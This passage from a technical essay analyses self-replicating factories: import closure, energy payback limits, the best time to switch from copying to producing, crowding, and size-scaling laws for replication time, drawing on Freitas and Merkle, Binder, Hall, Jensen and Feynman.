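tons of machinery a year, whatever its size. With 20 tons of imports a year and 96% closure, that is 500 tons. A 100-ton seed that doubles every year reaches 800 tons after three years. In the fourth year it would need 32 tons of vitamins to double again, so from then on it adds 500 tons a year. After ten years it weighs 4,300 tons instead of 102,400.

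Growth is linear only while wear is negligible. Replacement parts also contain vitamins, and a larger factory wears out more parts each year. If worn machinery has the same import content as new machinery, the factory stops growing when replacements use up all the imports, at a size of I / ((1 − c)d). The last two columns of the table are calculated for imports of 20 tons a year, and the final column also includes 5% wear.

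| Closure by mass | Imports per 100-ton copy | Imports for 1,023 copies | Most new machinery a year | Size at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons | 200 tons | 4,000 tons |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons | 500 tons | 10,000 tons |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons | 2,000 tons | 40,000 tons |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 102 tons | 20,000 tons | 400,000 tons |

If deliveries are fixed, raising closure from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the factory's size tenfold. If deliveries increase steadily, the factory can keep growing, though in the long run no faster than its supplier. A factory that could double every year but depends on a chip industry that doubles every five years will end up doubling every five years.

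An import limit also caps the replication fraction. At 4,300 tons and q = 1, the factory in the example makes 4,300 tons of goods a year, of which at most 500 can be new machinery, so its replication fraction by mass cannot exceed 12%. It can devote the other 88% to product without slowing its growth, provided the product contains no vitamin parts.

### Closure by weight, number and price

What "99% closed" means depends on how parts are counted. Freitas and Merkle distinguish the total number of parts from the number of different types, and point out that the definition of a part depends on context. A modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000 unique parts. The NASA team estimated that its seed would have about a million parts, possibly of only 1,000 kinds.

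At the $20,000 a ton used earlier for machinery, a 100-ton copy with those numbers is worth $2 million. Suppose it needs 10,000 imported microchips of 50 types, and each chip weighs 5 grams and costs $50.

| What is counted | Imported | Whole copy | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 50 kilograms | 100,000 kilograms | 99.95% |
| Number of parts | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Types of part | 50 | 1,000 | 95% |
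| Value | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | 75% |

On the Moon, closure by mass is the most useful of these, because freight costs far more than chips. On Earth, freight is cheap, so the value of the imports matters more. Closure by type roughly indicates how much design work remains, though it counts a new type of bracket the same as a new type of processor. None of the four figures measures how much equipment the factory would need to make the missing parts itself.

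Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, notes that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, which puts chips at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of equipment to product at about 35,000 to one. They calculate that the equipment, making one chip a minute, would produce its own mass in chips in about 24 days. This holds only if each chip weighs about an ounce, and it is not a replication time, because the equipment would have produced only chips and not another chip plant. They expect far lower ratios for molecular-scale machines, about 50 to one for a proposed robot arm that would build its own parts from atoms.

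Dependence on imports can also be deliberate. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria genetically engineered so that they cannot make thymidine, a component of DNA. The bacteria live in the gut, where thymidine is available, and die within 72 hours outside it. An owner who controls a factory's vitamin parts could similarly stop its growth by withholding them, although existing machines would keep running until they wore out.

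### The energy budget

Energy needs its own account because a generator, too, takes energy to build. Its energy payback time, P, is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into making it. If generating capacity grows at rate g, each year's new generators take a share of the current energy output equal to

energy share = gP

A factory growing at rate g must spend a share gP of its energy on new generators, where P is the energy payback time, the time a generator takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If g is 0.2 per year and P is one year, that share is a fifth. The share cannot exceed 100%, so g cannot exceed 1/P and the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.693P. If generators also wear out at rate d, replacing them raises the share to (g + d)P. Starting with more generators does not relax this limit, because the extra ones have to be copied as well.

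*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from Damon Binder's 2026 series, puts the energy payback time of today's utility-scale silicon panels at about a year. Such figures are calculated from the energy that goes into materials and processing, and they depend on how the output is counted. A panel's output looks more than twice as large when it is counted as the fuel a power station would have burned instead of as electricity, which is the relevant measure for a factory that runs on its own panels.

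Binder also calculates a payback time from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For an electrified economy supplied by solar panels, the power sector needs 1.57 years, including inputs that reach it indirectly through other industries. At the optimistic end, Open Source Ecology's *The Energy Question Has an Easy Solution*, a page on the wiki of an open-source hardware group, gives half a year for utility-scale solar power. This table shows the share of energy output that new generators would take, ignoring wear and delays:

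| Target doubling time | Payback 1.57 years | Payback 1 year | Payback 0.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| 5 years | 22% | 14% | 7% |
| 2 years | 54% | 35% | 17% |
| 1 year | impossible | 69% | 35% |
| 6 months | impossible | impossible | 69% |
| Shortest possible | 1.09 years | 0.69 years | 0.35 years |

The energy share is small if the factory grows slowly. If the factory doubles in about a year, the energy share takes most of the output, and the rest must run the mines, smelters and machine shops and make all the machinery other than panels.

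The same arithmetic applies to a real solar industry. If installed capacity grows by 40% in a year, g is 0.34, and with a one-year payback the industry uses about a third of the energy its panels generate. With a three-year payback, it would use all of that energy and supply no net energy until growth slowed or the panels improved.

Open Source Ecology describes a "solar breeder" that starts with 1 megawatt and puts half of its energy into new panels. With a half-year payback, g is 1 per year, and capacity reaches 20 million megawatts, roughly the world's total energy use, in 17 years. With today's one-year payback, it would take 34 years. Both figures leave out the construction lag, which raises the share of energy needed to grow at rate g to gP·exp(gL). With a one-year payback, an average lag of three months raises the shortest possible doubling time from 0.69 to 0.85 years.

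### Energy use in the lunar design

The NASA seed would use 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tons of machinery per working year, or about 540 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. If it made the 100 tons in one calendar year, with power only in lunar daylight, it would use half as much energy, 270 MJ per kilogram. The team's full range for power, 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, gives roughly 150 to 3,600 MJ per kilogram.

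Industry on Earth uses far less energy to make ordinary metals. In the figures Binder uses, a kilogram of steel takes about 13 MJ, copper 37 and aluminium 76. The lunar factory's budget also covers shaping, assembly and computing, but most of the power goes to the chemical plant, which has to process about 40 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. The 540 MJ used per kilogram of machinery is therefore about 13 MJ per kilogram of soil. If the factory were as efficient as an aluminium smelter, 1.7 megawatts would be enough to make about 700 tons of machinery a year, and the capacity of the machinery would limit growth long before power did.

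Making the 22-ton solar canopy takes 540 MJ per kilogram, which the canopy generates in 0.22 working years. If it only had to supply energy for copies of itself, it could double in about 0.15 working years. But it must also power the production of the other 78 tons of the factory. Generating enough energy to make all 100 tons takes one working year, so the energy limit on the factory's doubling time is 0.69 working years, the same as in the study's "fast exponential" case.

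### How far payback times could fall

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal. For most materials, according to Binder, this minimum is a few MJ to a few tens of MJ per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly narrowed the gap. A much shorter energy payback time therefore has to come mainly from using less material.

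Today's solar panels are heavy mostly because they must survive outdoors for decades. Binder's design lasts one year and is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two thin layers of perovskite (a light-absorbing crystal) inside. Robots roll it out on the ground and staple it down. Each square metre takes about 4.1 MJ to make and delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours. Including wiring and power conversion raises this to 1.7 days, and batteries for the night or 1,000 kilometres of transmission line would raise it further.

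At such speeds, the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels also becomes important. A smelter that runs for decades spreads the energy of its own construction over a great deal of metal. In an economy growing at rate g, however, the average machine is only 1/g old, so each panel has to carry a larger share of the energy that built the smelter. The payback time then rises with growth:

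P = P₀ + gS

P₀ is the payback time without factories, and P = P₀ + Sg is the payback time with them, where g is the growth rate. S is a sum over the 36 processes in Binder's supply chain, each weighted by the time its plant takes to use as much energy in production as it took to build. Since g cannot exceed 1/P, its maximum satisfies Sg² + P₀g = 1. For the design with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, P₀ is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared, so g is at most 0.054 per day, which is a doubling time of 13 days. Lags in the supply chain and in building the factories raise the doubling time to 16 days.

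| Design | Payback without factories | Shortest doubling, panels and grid only | With factories | With factories and lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

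These are calculated limits for a system that nobody has built, and Binder says the precise numbers should not be taken too seriously. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped develop the design and estimated how long each plant would take to build. Manufacturers do not yet make the perovskite cells at the scale required. Replacing Binder's lightweight plants with factories as capital-intensive as today's lengthens the last design's doubling time from 13 to 32 days, before counting lags. With twelve days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain, all four designs still double within about a month.

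If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy, the payback time of the last design would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days. The doubling times of one to three weeks are therefore largely due to present-day processes, factories and delays, and physical limits would allow faster growth. Some microalgae double in a couple of hours, though Binder points out that they cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

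Scarce elements would not limit growth until around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above present world power use, when the design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater could supply more iodine, and Binder expects that other panel designs could do without caesium. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and silicon chips, whose supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from physical principles.

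## When to copy and when to produce

The growth calculations so far use a constant replication fraction, but the best fraction can change over time. Suppose the owner wants as much product as possible by a deadline H years away and has no use for the factory afterwards. In the early years, a ton of output is worth more as machinery than as product, because the machinery has time to make more than its own weight in product. Close to the deadline, a new machine no longer has enough time to do that.

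### The best time to switch

With t years left before the deadline, a ton of new machinery can make qt tons of product, while a ton shipped to a customer is just one ton of product. Copying therefore gives more product when more than one replication time, 1/q, is left, and the advantage is larger still if the new machinery first makes further machinery. With less time left, shipping gives more. The comparison is the same for every ton the factory makes at a given moment, so splitting the output never beats putting all of it to the better use. If wear is negligible, the owner should set f to 1 until 1/q before the deadline and to 0 from then on.

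By the time of the switch, a seed of size K₀ has grown to K₀·exp(qH − 1). In the one replication time that remains, it makes its own mass in product:

total product = K₀ × exp(qH − 1)

A 100-ton seed with q = 1 and a ten-year deadline copies itself for nine years, reaches 810,000 tons, and makes 810,000 tons of product in the tenth year. If the fraction of output that goes into copies is held constant, the best fraction is about 0.89, which yields 91,000 tons of product. The factory then weighs about 710,000 tons at the deadline, but more than four fifths of it is under two years old and has had little time to make anything. An even split between copies and product yields 15,000 tons.

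Switching from copying to producing at some point matters more than the exact date of the switch. Switching a year too early still yields 596,000 tons, and switching half a year too late yields 668,000.

The working group at the 1979 Woods Hole workshop calculated how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon for power satellites with a total capacity of 500 gigawatts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group found that a 100-ton set of machines would need 6,000 years if it could not copy itself and less than 20 if it could.

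The first figure implies 167 tons of cells a year, or q = 1.67. If the machines make more machinery at the same rate, the formula gives a total time of 6.1 years, well within "less than 20". But machinery is probably harder to make than solar cells. If the machines make cells at the original rate but copy themselves more slowly, they can still meet a 20-year deadline as long as a copy takes no more than about two and a quarter years.

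The size of the task has little effect on how long self-copying machines take. A million tons for 500 gigawatts is 2 kilograms per kilowatt, but a year later the NASA team assumed 8 kilograms for its lunar factory's panels. At 8 kilograms, the task grows to 4 million tons. Machines that cannot copy themselves would then need 24,000 years, while machines that copy at q = 1.67 would need only ten months more than for a million tons.

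### Wear, delay, risk and early customers

Several complications change the date of the switch, but the switch is still abrupt. If machinery wears out at rate d, a new ton takes −ln(1 − d/q)/d years to make one ton of product, slightly longer than 1/q. After the switch, the owner should not replace worn parts, because the replacements would not have time to make their own weight in product. With a construction lag of L years, the last useful date to start a copy is L + 1/q years before the deadline. The table applies these and two other changes, one at a time, to the ten-year example.

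| Change | Copying stops before the deadline by | Total product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 years | 810,000 tons |
| 5% wear a year | 1.03 years | 504,000 tons |
| 15% wear a year | 1.08 years | 196,000 tons |
| Half-year construction lag | 1.50 years | 59,000 tons |
| Three-month shutdown for retooling | 1.25 years | 631,000 tons |
| 10% yearly risk of losing the whole factory | 1.05 years | 314,000 tons on average |

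Wear and delay reduce the total mainly by slowing growth over nine years. By comparison, they change the date of the switch only a little, except that a long lag shifts it by the full length of the lag.

Discounting, which counts later product as worth less, makes the switch earlier, as wear does, by about three weeks at 10% a year. Copying is never worthwhile if the discount rate and the wear rate together exceed q. If there is no deadline and the factory grows faster than the discount rate, delaying the switch another year always increases the discounted total. There is then no best date to stop copying unless something else, such as demand or space, limits growth.

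A risk of losing the whole factory has the same effect on the switch date as discounting, because product counts only if the factory survives to make it. The factory delivers 314,000 tons on average, but there is a 59% chance that it is lost before the switch and delivers nothing. An owner who can't accept that chance would ship some product earlier, which lowers the average. Accidents that destroy machines one by one act as extra wear.

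The switch from copying to producing is gradual when customers need deliveries from the beginning. If they take 20 tons a year from the first day, a fifth of the seed's output, the owner ends up with about a fifth less product. The 180 tons shipped in the first nine years reduce the tenth year's output by 162,000 tons. If the same deliveries begin after five years, when the factory weighs 14,800 tons, they reduce final output by only about 1,100 tons. The switch is also gradual whenever customers value the first tons more than later ones, as people living on the output of an automated economy would.

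Retooling instead favours a few large switches between copying and production. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest growing the lunar factory until it can meet current demand, reconfiguring it for production, and growing it again when demand rises. The factory could also do both at once, but they prefer separate phases if switching means rebuilding large parts of it.

Their suggestion replaces the deadline with a target for yearly output. A workshop plan in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) sets such a target. Once a lunar installation had copied itself, the pair would send 4,700 tons of material a year into space. Six more doublings, in less than two years, would raise this to 300,000 tons, enough for 90–96% of the mass of one power satellite a year. Meanwhile, a plant in orbit would spend one to two years building most of the machines for steady production. After that, f could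 fall to the break-even fraction, d/q. The workshop projected a doubling every four months without evidence from working equipment.

### Three copies each

A simpler plan gives each factory a fixed number of copies to make before it switches to making products. *Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980) compares several such plans, and Freitas and Gilbreath show two of them for the Moon. In both, each unit makes three copies and then only products. After nine replication times, there are 40 units if each unit builds its three copies at the same time, and 326 if it builds them one after another.

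If a unit builds its three copies together, they start work only after three replication times, so the total grows from 1 to 4, 13 and then 40 after nine replication times. If it builds them in sequence, the first copy is ready after one replication time and starts on its own first copy while its parent builds the second. Each interval then adds as many units as the previous three combined. The seed is followed by 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 81 and 149 new units, which brings the total, including the seed, to 326 after the same nine replication times.

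The table shows the effect of waiting separately from the effect of stopping after three copies. The last column assumes 100-ton units, a replication time of one year and a ten-year deadline, with every unit switching to making product after year nine.

| Plan | Units after nine replication times | Product by year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Three together, then product only | 40 | 5,500 tons |
| Three together, repeatedly | 64 | 6,400 tons |
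| Three in sequence, then product only | 326 | 38,400 tons |
| One after another without limit | 512 | 51,200 tons |

Waiting for three copies at a time costs a factor of eight in units, from 512 to 64. The limit of three copies costs much less. Under the sequential plan, about 84% of the units are copying at any time once growth has settled, so the plan resembles a constant f of 0.84 followed by a switch. It delivers 5,800 tons before the final year, whereas unlimited doubling delivers nothing until then. (All four totals are far below 810,000 tons because these factories start work only when complete.)

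The number of copies each unit makes may be limited to protect quality, since Darbro and von Tiesenhausen (1983) argue in *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems* that each successive copy is more likely to be defective. They also consider limiting the number of generations, because defects might accumulate along a line of descent. With three copies per unit and three generations after the seed, the sequential plan also ends with 40 units.

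In their paper, building copies together looks better than building them in sequence. With two copies per unit, it gives 127 units after six intervals, compared with 33. The ranking reverses because they count making a pair as one interval, as if two copies took no longer than one. Freitas and Merkle calculate that, for units that go on copying, building D copies together is faster if it takes less than log₂(D + 1) times as long as building one. Three copies must therefore take less than twice as long as one. A factory that saves a lot of time by building in batches might manage this, but one limited by how much soil it can process would not.

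### How large a factory for a given task

Hall, in an analysis published in 1999, fixed the size of the task and looked for the shortest time to finish it. If a machine of size s copies itself k times over and the whole population then turns to a task of size S, the total time, in replication times, is

k + S / (s × 2ᵏ)

The first term is the time spent copying, and the second is the time spent on the task. The sum is smallest when the population's total size, s × 2ᵏ, reaches 69% of S. A factory that grows continuously should instead keep copying until its size matches the full size of the task, as in the 810,000-ton example. Hall's machines grow more slowly because they have to finish whole copies, so they should stop copying earlier, when 1.44 replication times of work remain.

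Hall applied the rule to hypothetical molecular machines. A simple robot arm of 10 million atoms would copy itself in 28 hours, and the task is to build one complex factory of 2 trillion atoms, which could then copy itself in 2 milliseconds. A single arm would need more than 600 years to build the factory. If the arms first double 17 times, which takes 472 hours, the resulting 131,072 arms can build it in another 42 hours, for a total of about three weeks.

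The arms could also build a better machine first. Hall imagines a series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the last and able to copy itself twice as fast. Each design doubles twice, and the four machines then build one of the next design. (Four is 69% of 5.8.) The first step takes about 100 hours, the second 50 and the third 25, so the series never takes much more than 200 hours, however many designs it contains. Hall calls this "Zeno's Factory" and notes that the designs would all have to be ready at nearly the same time, which makes design work the real limit. Material and energy would also run short at some point.

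The 69% rule assumes that machines make product as fast as they copy themselves. Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, multiplies the 69% by the ratio of the copying rate to the production rate. Jensen's robots, called spiders, build trusses about 280 times as fast, by volume, as they build other spiders. They should therefore switch from copying to building trusses when their total volume is 0.25% of the volume of the trusses.

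For 27,400 kilometres of truss, 0.25% still means about 960,000 spiders. Jensen's seed carries electronics for only 3,000, and the worked example stops at 1,000. These would need 19 years to build the trusses by hand. Jensen therefore adds a middle stage in which the spiders build truss-making machines from local material. Each machine takes 10,550 spider-hours to build and then works 40 times as fast as a spider. Too few machines leave the trusses slow to build, and too many take up time that would be better spent on trusses. The best number is 604:

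| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling up to 1,000 spiders | 1,196 |
| Building 604 truss machines | 6,372 |
| Building the trusses | 6,638 |
| Total | 14,207 |

The total of 1.6 years covers only the trusses, with no mining or transport. In Jensen's simulation, building the whole station takes 12 years. Most of the benefit of truss machines comes from working around the shortage of imported electronics. With unlimited electronics and no other bottleneck, 960,000 spiders could finish the trusses in about three and a half months without truss machines.

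*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, by Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, describes this choice for robots made of the same kind of small, identical blocks as the structures they build. A robot can use a block in the structure, in another robot, or in a larger robot that carries more at once. Because the blocks are interchangeable, the swarm can change its replication fraction from one block to the next without retooling. More robots do not always help, because travel time and route planning grow with the structure. Larger robots partly make up for this. In simulations, swarms that built more and larger robots could build large structures more efficiently.

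There is much less evidence from hardware. MIT News described a fully autonomous version of the MIT group's system as still years away. In *Robotic Budding* (2026), a human operator steers a modular robot as it collects and docks the modules for a second robot of the same size. According to the paper, earlier physical reproduction by electromechanical robots was largely limited to simulations or specially prepared surroundings. The paper's experiments show that a robot can assemble another from finished modules, but they do not test when a swarm should stop copying.

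Copying and producing are the same thing if the product consists of replicating modules. *On the Exponential Growth of Geometric Shapes* (2023) describes a hypothetical planetary mission that needs many worm-like robots, each a chain of modules. A few modules copy themselves until there is one for each robot, and each of these then grows into a chain. If every module could copy itself in every round, making 1,000 robots of 100 modules each from a single module would take about 17 rounds, and every copy would become part of a robot.

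### Running out of room

Freitas and Merkle explain that Taneja and Walsh's crowding limit, which ends the doubling of units packed side by side, depends on the units' shape. Identical units can tile a plane as triangles, squares or hexagons, and doubling stops after three, four and five generations respectively. Hexagons stop at five because a neighbour blocks each unit's sixth side before the unit can use it. Once doubling stops, only units at the boundary can copy themselves, and the boundary grows with the square root of the number of units. For one layout of squares, the number of units after n replication times is 2n² − 6n + 8.

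| Replication times | Unlimited doubling | Squares in a plane | Share of squares that can still copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 | 24% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 688 | 11% |

Crowding makes the switch to production gradual. An enclosed unit can't copy, so it should start making product at once, while units at the edge keep copying until one replication time before the deadline. With 100-ton units and one-year copies, the squares make 25,600 tons of product in ten years, half as much as units with unlimited room. Over 20 years they make about 334,000 tons, while units with unlimited room make 52 million.

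Starting from several seeds far apart postpones the problem until the groups meet. When a shared resource such as ore runs short gradually, the logistic equation from ecology describes the growth, which slows in proportion to how much of the site's capacity is in use. At half capacity, each ton of output put into copying adds only half a ton of machinery, so the owner should stop copying two replication times before the deadline instead of one.

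Travel can impose a similar limit. Freitas and Merkle describe a population of interstellar probes that copy themselves every 500 years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light. The probes multiply exponentially at first, but later their number can grow only as fast as the volume of space they have had time to reach, which is proportional to the cube of time.

A single slow machine can also end exponential growth, even with plenty of space. One of Jensen's simulations starts with four spiders that depend on a base station making seven tiles an hour, and each new spider needs 13. After about 1,000 hours, 34 spiders are digging and 66 are assembling, which is as many as the station can keep busy. From then on the swarm gains one spider every two hours, however many it already has. Jensen's solution is to have the spare spiders build more tile-making machines, then trucks and diggers to supply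 them.

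## The Freitas–Merkle survey: size and replication time

Most of the replication times used so far are assumptions. We can check them against how long other things of the same mass take to copy themselves, a comparison Freitas and Merkle make in their 2004 book. The book covers mechanical models from the 1950s, the NASA lunar factory, natural replicators such as ribosomes, and designs for machines that would build with single molecules. Sipper (2005) counts 3,278 references in it.

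Freitas and Merkle classify replicators by 137 design properties, several of which affect the doubling time. These include when a machine copies itself and when it does other work, how many parents build each copy, and whether a half-built copy can already help. They also separate machines that make their own parts from machines that only assemble finished ones. The assemblers can copy themselves much faster because most of the work is in making the parts.

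### The trendline

The book plots replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, over a range of nearly 20 orders of magnitude. The line through the points is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. A one-kilogram replicator should take 206 days, and one that weighs 10,000 times as much should take ten times as long. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms the line gives 53 minutes, which is reasonable. For a 100-ton factory it gives ten years, whereas the NASA team assumed one.

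The table compares six of the artificial systems with the line. The auxons are small solar-powered robots from a 1995 proposal for self-expanding desert colonies. The mass of the LEGO robot is a guess.

| System | Mass | Replication time | Time on the line | Compared with the line | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed of an interstellar probe | 443 tons | 53.7 years | 14.6 years | 3.7 times slower | follows from an assumed 500-year building phase |
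| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years | 10 times faster | assumed |
| 3D printers | 200–500 kg | 1–3 months | 2.1–2.7 years | 8–32 times faster | estimate for real machines that cannot fully copy themselves |
| Auxons | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 1.2 years | 3 times faster | design estimate |
| LEGO robot | about 1 kg | 135 seconds | about 200 days | about 130,000 times faster | measured |
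| Merkle–Freitas molecular assembler | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg | 12 days | 13 minutes | 1,300 times slower | design estimate |

Freitas and Merkle write that the probe, the lunar factory and the auxons "all lie close to" the line. The chart covers such a wide range that a tenfold gap looks small on it. A gap that size matters to anyone planning a factory, because ten doublings take ten years at NASA's assumed rate and a century at the rate given by the line.

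A closer fit would not show much either, because nobody has built these three systems. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, gave the probe's seed 500 years to grow into a factory 781 times as heavy. Those 500 years span 6.66 growth times (the natural logarithm of 781), so the seed doubles about every 52 years, close to the plotted 53.7. If Freitas had allowed 250 years, the same equations would have halved the doubling time. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new probe, so a whole generation takes about 1,000 years. Plotting the generation time instead of the doubling time would put the point almost 20 times higher.

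The auxon point is plotted at 20 kilograms, roughly the mass of one robot, but Freitas and Merkle describe a colony that copies itself along with its tracks, kilns and solar panels. If the smallest complete colony weighed 20 tons, it would be 18 times faster than the line instead of three times.

The LEGO robot is the only one of the six that has copied itself, and it is the farthest from the line. It clicks together four ready-made modules that people have placed at known spots, which explains most of its distance from the line. Freitas and Merkle accept that replication time depends on factors besides mass, such as the number and size of the parts, how much the machine has to make from raw material, and how much of the control work happens elsewhere.

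The biological times also measure different things. For trees, Freitas and Merkle use the time to first flowering, for bacteria the time between divisions, and for mammals and birds only gestation. A 70-kilogram human therefore takes nine months, compared with 20 months on the line. But a newborn has to grow up before it can reproduce, and counting about 20 years from birth to parenthood puts humans 12 times above the line. Since a new factory normally starts work at full size, a time that includes growth to adulthood is arguably the fairer comparison.

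### Why smaller machines should copy themselves faster

Small machines are faster for a good mechanical reason, though the trendline may be a poor forecast for any one factory. An arm half as long moves half as far, so at the same speed it finishes each motion in half the time. The parts it handles weigh an eighth as much, so it moves a quarter as much material per hour. But the arm also weighs an eighth as much, so its specific output, q, doubles. Replication time is therefore proportional to length, and so to the cube root of mass.

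The same law holds for a factory in which small machines make small parts and larger machines join them. In a design by Merkle, four half-size cubes feed each full-size cube. The half-size cubes run twice as fast, so the four supply eight subassemblies in the time the large cube needs to join eight. Freitas and Merkle show that adding another stage of twice the size raises the factory's mass eightfold and its output fourfold, so the factory takes twice as long to make its own mass.

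In animals and plants, replication time instead rises with the fourth root of mass, probably because branching networks such as blood vessels supply their tissues. If a replicator becomes 1,000 times heavier, its replication time rises 10-fold under the cube-root law and 5.6-fold under the fourth-root law. If a 100-ton factory could copy itself in a year, a 100-kilogram version would need 37 days under the cube-root law and 65 under the fourth-root law.

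Hall found that a factory could in principle match the biological law if its pipes became longer and wider by different factors at each stage. His example is a box with sides in the ratio 1 to 1.26 to 1.59, which divides into two smaller boxes of the same shape. Whether real assembly machinery would fit this layout is an open question.

These laws apply when one design is made larger or smaller, not when more units are added. Two 100-ton factories together weigh 200 tons and still double in a year. A kilogram of bacteria doubles as fast as a single bacterium, as long as every cell can reach food. An industry can therefore be enormous and still double quickly if its essential machines are small and its supply lines keep up.

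Large organisms have a second disadvantage, according to Freitas and Merkle. Offspring mass rises only with the three-quarter power of adult mass, so offspring mass as a share of adult mass falls with the fourth root of adult mass. A species 10,000 times heavier than another produces offspring with a tenth of the relative mass and takes ten times as long to do so. Freitas and Merkle say that it "remains to be fully investigated" whether such laws apply to machines. There is some reason to doubt that they apply to self-replicating factories, since a factory that builds full-size copies has offspring equal to 100% of its own mass, whatever its size.

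### Are large replicators commercially hopeless?

Freitas and Merkle argue that the difference in speed matters economically. They suggest that a typical machine shop or industrial park might copy itself in months to a year. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years at that rate. During that time the owner would pay skilled people to operate the machines remotely and have nothing to sell, and would end up with an old and possibly obsolete factory. Given discounting, depreciation and venture investors who want their money back in three to five years, they consider most such projects unviable.

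Replicators built with nanotechnology might copy themselves in 1,000 seconds. The book gives 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, as the time for a millionfold expansion at that speed. But a millionfold expansion requires about 20 doublings, which would take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. This correction strengthens the book's case for small machines.

The case against large replicators is weaker than it looks. If a seed doubles every year for 20 years, its machinery will be worth a million times the original at constant prices, or 27,000 times after discounting at 20% a year. Prices would surely fall if supply rose that much. Half of the machinery would be less than a year old, and the owner could revise the design with each generation.

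The owner can also shorten the wait by starting with more seeds. Starting with a thousand instead of one saves about ten doublings, and selling part of the output during the build-out brings in revenue. Funding can also come from outside venture capital. Utilities finance nuclear plants that take around ten years to build, and large technology companies now fund data centres from their own revenue and long-term debt. A build-out of several years therefore doesn't by itself rule out funding, although those investors can usually identify customers, and nobody has yet demonstrated a working self-replicating factory.

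Wages are a more serious problem. Suppose a 100-ton unit is worth $2 million, makes $2 million of machinery a year and needs ten operators at $100,000 each. The owner must sell half of the output to pay them, so the replication fraction by value cannot exceed 0.5. Ignoring wear, the shortest doubling time rises from 0.69 to 1.39 years. After a millionfold expansion, the owner would also need more than ten million operators, more than most firms could hire at any wage.

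If machines did this work, the argument from wages would disappear, though the owner would still have to pay for electricity, computing and imported parts. The argument from impatience might get stronger, because nobody would put money into a factory that doubles every ten years if ordinary investments doubled every year. Whether a doubling time of two years is slow or extremely fast depends on how quickly other investments in the same economy grow.

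### Feynman's miniature machine shop

The engineer Carl Feynman has proposed a way to get the speed of small machines without nanotechnology. His 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes a machine shop in a metal shed one metre across. The shop weighs 50 kilograms and contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a mill, a lathe, a grinder, an oven and tools for making wire, screws, bearings and motor windings. AI software in a distant data centre runs it. The shop builds a second shop next to itself from a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

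Feynman begins with a full-size shop, which weighs 6,250 kilograms according to one of his comments under the post. He took the prices of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated everything else as wages. This came to about one year of a machinist's work, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then made three adjustments:

- Machines a fifth of the size work five times as fast.
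- A robot that never rests works about four times as many hours as a person.
- The robot is clumsier, which doubles the time.

The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. The factor of 1/5 comes from the cube-root law, since the small shop has 1/125 of the mass. The fourth-root law would give nearly eight weeks. Feynman expects each shop to make at least seven copies before it wears out. This limit hardly slows growth, because even if each shop made exactly seven, one after another, the population would grow 1.99-fold per cycle instead of doubling.

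At ten doublings a year, one shop becomes about a thousand by the end of the first year and about a billion by the end of the third. The small shops can only make small parts, so Feynman would do nearly all the copying at the smallest scale and build larger machines at the end. Here again the shops switch from copying to production, but the designer also chooses their size.

The main weakness is that different costs scale with different powers of size, from the zeroth (no change) to the third. Feynman notes that electric motors have to be relatively larger in a small machine and that ovens don't scale well. Steelmaking is worse, because a small batch of molten metal loses heat too fast. He guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre, enough for about 100 shops, so the steel mill can't shrink along with everything else.

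The number of parts doesn't shrink either, so a small shop has as many screws to turn and decisions to make as a large one, and the robot has to do this work five times as fast. If a tenth of the original working time doesn't shrink, the replication time rises from five weeks to seven. If half of it doesn't, the time rises to nearly 16 weeks, which is still fast but loses most of the gain from miniaturisation.

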